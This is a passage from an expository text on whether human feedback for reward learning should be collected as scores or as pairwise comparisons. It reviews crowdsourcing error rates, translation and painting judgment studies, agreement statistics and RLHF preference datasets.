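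The experiments tested a plausible argument for always asking for scores. Scores for two tables show which one ranks higher, but the scores can't be recovered from that comparison. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on data can add information about what the data describe. A comparison derived from scores therefore can't contain more information than the scores, so asking for comparisons seems only to lose information.

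The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons calculated from the scores. A person who compares two tables directly gives a new answer, which may contain less error than the two scores would have. It takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

### Errors and times

Shah and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They accepted only people with at least 100 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 95%, and paid 20 cents per task. They gave each task to 100 workers, whom they randomly assigned to score items or compare them. Scorers typed a number for each item, such as a person's age in years. Comparers saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

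Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons so that they could count mistakes the same way for both groups. They took a worker's answers to consecutive questions and checked whether the right item had the higher number, counting a tie as half an error. The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for these they counted how often answers disagreed with each other. The 2015 figures follow, with median times for the whole task.

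| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Seconds to compare | Seconds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 6% | 17% | 98 | 181 |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 | 144 |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 | 525 |
| Frequency of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 | 134 |
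| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% (disagreement) | 42% (disagreement) | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of an image to the search "Internet" | 31% (disagreement) | 35% (disagreement) | 105 | 185 |

The 2014 paper gives different figures for the same seven tasks. The error rate for scoring distances changed most, from 46% in 2014 to 20% in 2015. Scoring errors were also higher in 2014 for misspellings (46%), piano notes (31%) and circles (18%). Disagreement was lower in 2014 for taglines (29% when comparing, 31% when scoring) and search results (22% and 27%). Two of the times also differ. In 2014, comparing misspellings took 144 seconds and scoring distances took 305 seconds. Comparing did better than scoring on all seven tasks in 2014, but on only six in 2015.

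The advantage is largest for circles. By the first section's calculation for noisy comparisons, an answer that is right 94% of the time supplies about 0.67 bits, compared with 0.34 for one that is right 83% of the time. Most of the other gaps are small. With about 50 workers per version and perhaps four to a dozen pairs per worker, differences of two to four percentage points could be due to chance alone. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap for circles, and it probably doesn't explain the one for piano notes.

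Shah and colleagues propose that the gaps arise because people compare two items without first scoring each one, and they cite Stewart and colleagues on relative judgment. A worker can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating what share of its box either one fills, and making that estimate adds error. In the misspelling task, a worker has to read both paragraphs and count the misspellings in either version, which may be why the two error rates are almost the same.

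The last two rows of the table measure disagreement between workers, which can be higher than their error rate. Two workers who each make independent mistakes on 30% of questions disagree on 42% of them. Workers may also disagree because they have different tastes. Judging taglines is the task most like stating a preference, and comparing had no advantage on that task in the later figures.

### What one comparison is worth

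A pair of scores shows how far apart two items are as well as which is better, so fewer mistakes are not enough to make comparisons the better form. Suppose a person's impression of each table varies around its true quality with variance σ². A rating is that impression expressed as a number, so the difference between two independent ratings has variance 2σ². In Thurstone's simplest case, a person compares two tables by subtracting one impression from the other, but reports only which is larger.

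If the tables are almost equally good, the person prefers each about half the time. Over n comparisons, the observed share of preferences for table A has variance 0.25/n. A true difference of one σ would raise that share at a rate of about 0.282, the height of the bell curve at its centre divided by √2. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore

0.25 / 0.282² × σ²/n ≈ 3.14σ²/n

so each comparison contributes as much as a measurement with variance 3.14σ². It takes 157 comparisons to match 100 pairs of ratings. The exact factor is π/2. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that this is also the smallest possible penalty for estimating the average of a bell curve from one-bit messages instead of full measurements, when there are many of them.

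With the same noise, a comparison therefore gives less information than a pair of ratings. It does better only if the noise in the judged difference has less than 64% of the variance it has in a pair of ratings, if the comparison takes less than 64% of the time, or if smaller reductions in both together make up the loss. In the tasks of Shah and colleagues, comparing took 73% of the scoring time for taglines and between 44% and 60% for the other six tasks. Speed alone would be enough in those six if the aim were only to measure the difference within each pair.

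With many items, ratings gain another advantage, because each rating helps measure every difference that involves its item. Ten ratings give all 45 differences among ten tables, while five comparisons give five. If d items are nearly equal, both methods use the same number of answers with the same noise, and every pair is compared equally often, the squared error of comparing is π(d − 1)/(2d) times that of rating. This ratio is 0.79 for two items, 1.05 for three and 1.41 for ten. Comparisons were not much faster to answer, either. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored, and one comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as one score.

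These figures are for well-matched pairs. As the difference between the items grows, a comparison gives less information about its size, while the variance of the difference between two ratings stays at 2σ².

| True difference (in σ) | How often the person picks the better item | Variance per comparison (in σ²) | Comparisons needed to match one pair of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
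| 1.4 | 84% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2.8 | 97.7% | 15 | 7.6 |
| 4.2 | 99.9% | 137 | 69 |

The best pairs are therefore those that might be close in value, given what the robot knows. Likewise, in the threshold version of a reward-value query, the best threshold is one that might be close to the true value. According to *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019), yes-or-no answers are most useful when the threshold lies at the true value and may be very inefficient when it lies far away. For example, someone who values a straight fork at 50 will answer "yes" whether the threshold is 5, 10 or 20.

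Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) argue in *When Less Is More* that in comparisons, too, plain answers of "A" or "B" can recover a ranking better than graded answers, which also indicate how strongly the person prefers one item.

### A theorem with a very wide gap

Shah and colleagues tried to work out in general when comparing gives better estimates. Their 2014 theorem deals with d items whose qualities lie between −B and B, and with n answers spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. It gives the average squared error per item for the best possible method, under the qualities that are hardest for that method to estimate. When scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c, this error is

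σ_c² × d/n

When comparisons have noise σ_o in the judged difference, and n is large enough, the error lies between

0.0008 × κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the most lopsided pair possible, κ is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one. It is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as that pair becomes more lopsided.

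All three expressions contain the factor d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves the error of scoring and both limits on the error of comparing. Once there are enough answers, the choice between the forms therefore depends on how noisy each form is and how far apart the items are, not on the number of items or answers.

The theorem's bounds are too loose to show how low the noise has to be in practice. If B = 1 and σ_o = 1, a person picks the best item over the worst 97.7% of the time. κ is then about 0.022, and the error of comparing lies between 0.000018 × d/n and 10,100 × d/n. Comparing is guaranteed to have the smaller error only if σ_c is above about 100, and scoring only if σ_c is below about 0.004. Any realistic task falls between these two values. Even with κ at its maximum of 0.25, the upper bound on the error is 400,000 times the lower one. The 2015 paper restates the result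 without numerical constants and leaves the exact boundary to future work.

The variance calculation gives a more useful threshold, but it applies only to a large number of nearly equal items. For these, comparing gives better estimates than scoring if σ_o is less than about 1.13 × σ_c. The error rates in the seven tasks do not guarantee this. Subtracting one score from another gives noise of √2 × σ_c, or about 1.41 × σ_c, so a lower error rate for direct comparisons implies only that σ_o is below that. The 2015 paper inferred that σ_o is below σ_c, but Shah et al. corrected the limit to √2 × σ_c in the 2016 journal version. If σ_o is between 1.13 and 1.41 times σ_c, people make fewer mistakes when they compare, but the same number of scores gives better estimates.

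Comparisons also require a good choice of pairs. If a robot compares table 1 with table 2, table 2 with table 3 and so on, errors accumulate along the chain. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of answers, doubling the number of items at least quadruples the worst-case error per item in a chain, but only doubles it if the robot compares all pairs or compares every table with one common reference table. They also tested five arrangements of pairs on circles, ages and distances, with 140 workers per task. The results broadly followed the theory, and comparing all pairs did best while the chain did worst.

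### Pooling the answers of five workers

Shah and colleagues also checked the final estimates directly. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the quality of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. Only three of the seven tasks were suitable, because the tagline and search-result tasks had no correct answers, no two workers saw the same circles, and the pairs of photographs did not link all the people into one connected set.

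| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank agreement, comparing | Rank agreement, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Kendall's tau measures rank agreement as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparing gave a better order than scoring in all three tasks. On squared error, the two methods practically tied for misspellings, and comparing did modestly better for piano notes.

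The distance task shows by far the largest benefit, but that result is doubtful. A rank agreement of 0.085 means that the pooled scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the 46% error rate that Shah and colleagues published in 2014, but it is hard to reconcile with the later rate of 20%, since pooling five workers should not make the order so much worse. The pooled results are the same in all versions of the work, so they may not reflect whatever correction changed the error rate.

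### Trying both forms first

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few pilot answers in each form on items with known answers, then estimating the noise and choosing the form accordingly. Since their theorem gives no usable threshold, it is better to estimate the items' values from each set of pilot answers and see which estimates are closer to the truth. The two sets should take the same amount of working time.

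A small pilot will reveal only large differences. It needs about 130 independent answers for each form of question to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one for circles (6% against 17%) at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap like the one for distances (17% against 20%), it needs about 2,600.

Answers about preferences are harder to check, because there is no independent record of, for example, how a family likes its table set. Asking the same question twice measures noise but not bias. Ghosal and colleagues had people answer according to a reward function the robot already knew, which makes their answers checkable, but people may answer differently when they consult their own taste.

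Another option is to create items that differ in quality by design. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and asked 51 lawyers to judge them. The lawyers alternated between comparing pairs and scoring single answers with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The better version won 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% of the time in rubric scores, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

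However, the better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing. Without that part, the comparisons would be right only about 56% of the time. They point out that a good legal answer may have to be long, so the lawyers were not necessarily biased. The result also applies to detailed rubrics, which take much more work than a single overall score.

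### When badly calibrated scores still help

The error rates in the seven tasks come from scores by the same worker, so a worker who scores everything too high still puts the items in the right order. Combining scores from different people is harder because they use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual raters' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of ones and fives ranged from 10% to 81%. Simple corrections often fail. John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried to adjust for differences between reviewers and found that this generally did harm.

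Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that each person's scores can contain useful information beyond their order, though many researchers have concluded otherwise. They allow each reviewer to distort the true values in any way that still gives better items higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked the items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess at random which is better.

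Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better table 9 and the worse one 7, while a strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2. Choosing the table with the higher score always means choosing the lenient reviewer's table, which is right half the time. But the gap between the scores is informative. It is 9 − 2 = 7 when the lenient reviewer has the better table, and only 7 − 4 = 3 when the lenient reviewer has the worse one. Wang and Shah therefore choose the table with the higher score with probability

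(1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap)

With a gap of 7, the rule has a 93.75% chance of being right. With a gap of 3, it has an 87.5% chance of choosing the wrong item, so its chance of being right is 12.5%. The average is 53.1%, slightly better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that the average is above 50% for any two items and any distortions of the permitted kind. They also prove that no rule without a random element can guarantee this. Choosing the item with the higher mean or median score cannot guarantee it either, however many reviewers there are.

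An extension of the method handles longer rankings in which each reviewer scores two items. It starts with an order that agrees with every reviewer's own ranking, then uses the gaps between scores to reconsider the order of neighbouring items where the rankings don't determine it. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, the extended method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only rankings.

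The randomised rule's guaranteed gain over a coin toss can be very small, and the rule does worse than trusting the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. In one simulation with perfect calibration, trusting the higher score was always right, while the randomised rule removed about 25% of the errors of a coin toss. When one reviewer added a full point to values between 0 and 1, trusting the higher score did no better than a coin toss, and the randomised rule removed about 9% of the errors.

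This result is compatible with those from the seven crowdsourced tasks. Wang and Shah assume that asking people for scores would produce the same order as asking them for rankings, which the data processing argument requires. They expect this assumption to hold when people take their time, as in peer review, but say it may fail in quick online jobs, where ranking is also often easier and faster than scoring.

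Their argument can also apply to one person whose standards change from day to day. If a family member is generous on Monday and strict on Friday, the two days act as two reviewers, and the gaps between their scores still carry some information. The guarantee requires that tables be assigned to days at random. A robot that improves during the week and shows each new attempt as it finishes violates this condition, because the person always scores the better tables on Friday.

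## Rating and comparing translations and paintings

Questions about translations and paintings, like those about taglines in the crowdsourced tasks, have no correct answers, so researchers usually measure agreement instead of accuracy, either between people or between one person's answers to the same question on two occasions. Two studies measured agreement for both ratings and comparisons, with different results. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found the two about equally reliable for translations, and ratings more useful for training. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of Chinese paintings, found comparisons more reliable.

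### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if people disagree systematically. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "0" and six are "1". Two answers drawn at random from these 20 would differ 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time, so α is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.1.

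For ratings, α uses the squared difference between scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. If every score is the item's true quality plus independent noise, α is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. At an α of 0.23, noise contributes more than three times as much variance as quality does. For comparisons without ties, where each side wins half the time, people who are each right about 74% of the time would reach an α of 0.24.

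The value of α also depends on the items, because people agree more easily about things that differ a lot. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who compared how well captions fitted images agreed 95% of the time, and a chance-corrected measure similar to α was 0.85. The paper attributes this agreement partly to pairs whose items differed widely in quality. An α for paintings therefore can't be compared directly with an α for translations.

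### Students judging translations

Kreutzer and colleagues took 400 German sentences from TED talks and had two programs translate each into English. They chose translations that were similar in length but differed in quality by an automatic measure. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen other students saw the translations in pairs and picked the better one or answered "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether each student answered consistently.

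People agreed with each other almost equally on both forms, with an α of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the groups were small. The results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for ratings to an advantage of about 0.26 for comparisons, and reliably detecting a true difference of 0.11 would take roughly 55 people per group.

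The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them, scoring the tasks 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 is very easy. Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error, and comparers had trouble choosing between translations that were similar or equally bad. The comparers all preferred the same translation when one had "multi-tent communities" and the other had "multicellular communities". They split almost evenly when one said that some plans offered "the people something" between two and 59 funds and the other said "people anything".

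Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's scores. For example, if one person's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5 from the first and a 3 from the second both become +1. Standardising raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28. This was the only significant difference between people's agreement scores, so even standardised ratings were not significantly more reliable than comparisons.

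Standardising scores can only remove differences in how people use the scale. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people who scored the output of eight systems gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlation between any two of them was about 0.17, but α was only 0.014, because differences in leniency lower α but don't affect correlation. Standardising would raise α only to about the level of the correlation. The remaining disagreement includes different opinions about which system is better.

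Standardising ratings can also remove real information. If one rater happens to receive better translations than another, that rater's higher average is correct, and standardising erases it. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites earlier work in which standardising helped programs predict the quality of single translations but could make them worse at ranking whole translation systems.

### Where 0.51 against 0.39 comes from

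Later papers present the result as clearly favoring ratings. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, quote an α of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, and conclude that comparisons are not easier to judge for translation. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) also cites the original experiment as evidence that ratings are more reliable. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated both figures after removing people who often contradicted themselves.

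| Answers included | Standardised ratings (α) | Comparisons (α) |
|---|---|---|
| All people, all translations | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Self-consistent people only | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Translations with less disagreement only | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The cut-off for keeping a person was a self-agreement of 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues chose these values after plotting agreement against the cut-off, and they did not test them on new people. Five people form only ten pairs, so one unusual person could shift the result considerably. In the last row of the table, which reverses the order, they kept all the people and removed up to 30% of the items, those that divided opinion most. The 2020 paper attributes the 0.39 to this removal of items, but the original table lists it as the result of removing people.

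The filtered figures suggest that screening raters can be worthwhile. Testing 16 raters and keeping eight may give much more consistent scores. But a fair test of the two forms would require fixing the screening rule beforehand and keeping the same share of raters for each.

### What a program learns from the answers

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two versions of a neural network to predict the reward of a translation. One learned to predict the average standardised rating. The other learned from comparisons to give the preferred translation a higher reward, using the choice formula with two options and β = 1. Because there were few human answers, both versions also trained on 90,000 translations with automatic scores.

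Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether the predicted rewards correlated with the number of edits needed to turn each of 1,314 new translations into a human one. The rank correlation, counting fewer edits as better, was 0.22 for the network trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. They also used each network's rewards to improve a translation program and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Training on human translations of the talks could have added up to 7 points.

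They argue that reliable answers make better reward models, but their own simulations suggest another cause for the gap between ratings and comparisons. Ratings still did better when automatic scores replaced the students' answers and removed human error, with correlations of 0.26 against 0.13 and BLEU scores of 28.2 against 27.8. One likely reason is that the test ranked translations of many sentences in one list, while each comparison involved two translations of the same sentence. Unlike ratings, these comparisons contain no information about whether one sentence's translation is better than another's.

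Screening the raters had little effect on learning either. It raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51, but the correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 and BLEU stayed at 28.1. Fewer answers per translation may have offset the gain in consistency.

Tan and Monz found the opposite about training, using a much larger collection of human ratings. They turned the ratings into pairs and trained a model to put the higher-rated translation first, by a margin that depended on the difference in ratings. It ordered translation systems correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a model that started from the same network but learned to predict the ratings. For single translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. Nobody had compared translations for this purpose, so the advantage came from how the model used the ratings. A developer can therefore ask for ratings and still train on comparisons.

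### Experts judging paintings

The painting study (dataset PPAINT) had the same people both rate and compare paintings. Its 15 experts came from fine-arts academies, and five worked on each category, which were flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each group judged 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5, which gave 3,750 scores. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed, which gave 45,900 comparisons.

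The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. For comparisons, they used Elo, a rating method from chess. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, and surprising results cause larger changes. They then measured agreement in four ways and averaged the results over the 15 combinations of category and quality.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
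|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W, agreement among the five experts' rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of good, medium and poor trios in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs that an expert orders as the whole panel does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For five experts, it equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the average rank correlation between pairs of experts, so the values in the table correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62. W was higher for comparisons than for ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations. By a related calculation, the gap between the two methods was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour.

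*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* presents comparisons as a remedy for differences in how experts use the scale. Coarse scores are a more plausible cause of these gaps than leniency. Leniency alone cannot explain them, because it doesn't change an expert's ranking unless the scores hit the end of the scale. Coarse scores, however, produce ties. Even an expert who uses all five scores equally often gives the same score to both items in 18% of the pairs, and one who gives mostly ones and fives ties many more.

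### Whether equal numbers close the gap

The experts spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. For each quality, each expert rated each painting once but judged it in about 24 comparisons, and Elo averages out much of the noise. The values of W therefore compare one rating with many comparisons. The researchers still call the advantage intrinsic to comparing, and cite two checks in their appendices.

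One check converts each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same 612 pairs. The experts agreed less on these outcomes than on their direct comparisons, with an α of 0.309 against 0.373. All five agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the outcomes came from ratings and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Because the check does not use Elo, it is good evidence that one comparison is more consistent than the difference between two ratings. But each expert's 612 outcomes still come from only 50 ratings, so the check does not equalise the number of judgments used to rank the paintings.

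The other check equalises the number of experts. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, against 0.791 for a ranking from one expert's ratings. The expert still made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each quality. Each ranking was also checked against the panel that used the same form, and that panel included the expert.

Neither check shows which form gives the better ranking for the same number of answers or the same working time. Fifty comparisons could not put 50 paintings in order, because that takes at least 215 even without mistakes. Two ratings per painting from each expert might be enough to match the comparisons. If all the disagreement between experts were momentary noise, averaging the two ratings would raise the correlation between experts from 0.62 to 0.77, above the 0.74 for comparisons. The ratings would take about 14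 hours in total. The real gain would be smaller, because repeating a question does not remove lasting differences in taste.

The researchers could probably also have used fewer comparisons. When they repeated the process with a language model's answers instead of the experts', the ranking had almost stopped changing well before 612 pairs.

### Fixing the scale with trusted ratings

Comparisons alone don't determine absolute scores, because adding 100 Elo points to every painting's score changes none of the predicted choices. The experts also never compared a landscape with a flower painting, so the Elo scores of the two groups cannot be compared. For a household robot, ten comparisons may show that one table is better than another without showing whether either is acceptable.

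The painting researchers used ratings to supply the missing scale. For each category and quality, they looked for two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings agreed most closely. These anchors received target values 400 Elo points apart for each step in score. After every pass through the comparisons, the method moved the anchors 15% of the way back to their targets, while the comparisons determined where the other paintings fell. An S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors then converted an Elo value q into a score from 1 to 5:

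score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

The numbers a and b are the same for all 15 combinations of category and quality, which puts them on a common scale.

To test the result, the researchers repeated the calculation with a version of the choice formula that allows for ties. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by 0.157 points on average, and a statistical test found no significant difference between their score distributions in any of the 15 combinations. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.282 points, and only eight combinations showed no significant difference. The order of the paintings hardly depended on the anchors. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.995 with them and 0.999 without. The methods' agreement does not establish that the scores are right, since both used the same anchors and the researchers chose the 400-point spacing partly because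 it made the methods agree.

A similar problem arises in training. Tan and Monz found that a model trained only to put the better translation first kept increasing its scores without limit, so they added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3. *Remedy-R* (2025) instead rewards a model both for ordering two translations correctly and for giving scores close to the human ones.

People can also give scores while they compare. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors and scored translations from 0 to 100%, with a written description for each range of scores. Showing three translations together instead of one reduced the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two translators' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points. The translators did not become more consistent with themselves, and a stronger translation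 on the screen slightly lowered the scores of the others.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Translations | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 students rated and 14 others compared | The same 15 experts did both |
| Help with the rating scale | A label for each score | Reference paintings for each score |
| Comparisons per item | One, or two for repeated items | About 24 per quality |
| What the agreement figure describes | Single answers | Mostly rankings built from many answers |
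| Differences in leniency | Removed by standardising | Mostly removed by ranking |

Kreutzer and colleagues assigned different people to each form of question, so they could not separate the effect of the form from differences between the people. The painting study avoided this problem by using the same experts for both forms, but the experts always made comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings. Expertise alone does not explain why the studies' findings differ, because professional translators show only a small advantage for comparing.

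In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professionals mark errors in single translations and, in another task, choose the better of two. Agreement (α) on which translation was better was slightly higher with choosing than with marking errors, at 0.238 versus 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.240 versus 0.235 for English to German. Marking errors in two translations side by side gave the highest agreement, at 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. Song and colleagues had chosen translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder to reach.

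The closest equivalent for paintings is the pair of α values for single outcomes, 0.309 and 0.373. By this measure, comparing has a small advantage for translations and a larger one for paintings. Much of the apparent conflict comes from contrasting the gap between 0.51 and 0.39, which depends on the screening of people, with the gap between 0.697 and 0.795, which depends on Elo's averaging.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

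High agreement does not prove that people are right. Suppose that true quality and each person's own noise contribute equally to the variation in scores. Agreement, measured by α, is then 0.50, and one person's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Now suppose that everyone also prefers long translations, and that this preference adds as much variation to the scores as quality does but is unrelated to quality. This shared bias raises α to 0.67 and lowers the correlation with quality to 0.58.

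Song and colleagues recount how the main annual evaluation in translation research adopted direct scores from 0 to 100, which are reliable if at least 15 people judge each item. As translation programs improved, this method wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output.

Both main studies partly check their results against something other than agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues compared predicted rewards with the edits needed to match human translations, but a good translation can use different words from the human one. The painting study used groups of good, medium and poor paintings, but experts had settled these groups by discussion, so a bias shared by the profession could affect both the groups and the answers.

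Two experts who disagree may each report their own taste accurately, so low agreement between people is not always a defect. A robot learning one person's taste depends more on whether that person gives the same answer when asked again. Only the translation study gives comparable figures for this, 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons. Consistent answers don't necessarily reflect translation quality, since a person who always picks the longer translation would score a perfect 1.

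## Rating, ranking and marking the answers of language models

People who judge a language model's answers have much the same task as the students who judged translations. Chatbot developers collect such judgments in large numbers, and some have asked for several forms of judgment on the same texts.

### How developers collect answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which teaches it to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Developers then usually train it on demonstrations, requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. After that, they train it on comparisons between answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators rank different answers and a reward model learns from the rankings to score answers.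 Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA asked annotators to compare two answers to a request. The annotators first scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then judged one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other and explained their choice in writing. The researchers coded these judgments as 1, 2 or 3, with a sign to show which answer was preferred. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal.

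Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these three judgments were more than two steps apart, and the pairs whose average rounded to zero, about 22%. This left 7,118 pairs. Over these steps, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a chance-corrected measure similar to α. The final figure is a poor measure of the annotators' reliability, because the steps select judgments that agree and would raise agreement even among people who answered at random.

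NVIDIA's next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large. More than 6,400 people compared 40,476 pairs of answers, grading each preference and giving short written reasons. The researchers required a relevant degree for judging science questions and work experience for judging programming. Automatic checks can now replace human judgment for much of mathematics and programming, but not for questions such as whether a story is engaging. The researchers also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge answers.

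Some papers combine several forms of question. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer separately for factual support, safety and format, then compare the answers as wholes. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) combines a comparison with yes-or-no questions about whether each answer leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, and asks for written reasons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) calls annotated pairs the standard for models that handle images and text, but proposes training reward models without human labels.

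### When scores and comparisons disagree

A developer who already has scores could turn them into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested how well this works in *Peering Through Preferences*. They asked people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7, and separately to say which of two answers was better, with ties allowed.

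| Verdicts from scores and from comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one form only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's scores and comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. When both forms produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Ties were more common with scores (41%) than with comparisons (31%), partly because people gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7.

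The disagreement is still large. Unrelated verdicts would have matched about 33% of the time, not far below the observed 40.6%. But the form of question need not be the main cause, since people also disagree with each other when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between scores and comparisons was 63.1%, so changing the form of question produced no more disagreement than changing the person.

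Written explanations show some differences in what people paid attention to. In one case, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. Like a preference reversal between bets, this could not happen if everybody applied one fixed standard.

In the NVIDIA data, by contrast, the strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. The way the data were collected helps to explain this. The same people scored and compared the texts, saw both texts while scoring, and made the comparison immediately afterwards. The researchers had also removed the judgments that disagreed most. A high correlation under these conditions does not mean that scores from one group can replace comparisons by another.

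Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also report that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still showed a consistent preference, and conclude that comparisons can separate answers more finely. However, their processing can create a preference where none exists. Suppose people see no difference between two answers and, with no option to call a tie, choose "slightly better" for one at random. Three judgments will all agree a quarter of the time. Among five judgments, at least three will always agree, and the processing keeps those three. A mixture of pairs with three and five such judgments could therefore produce the 45.5% figure.

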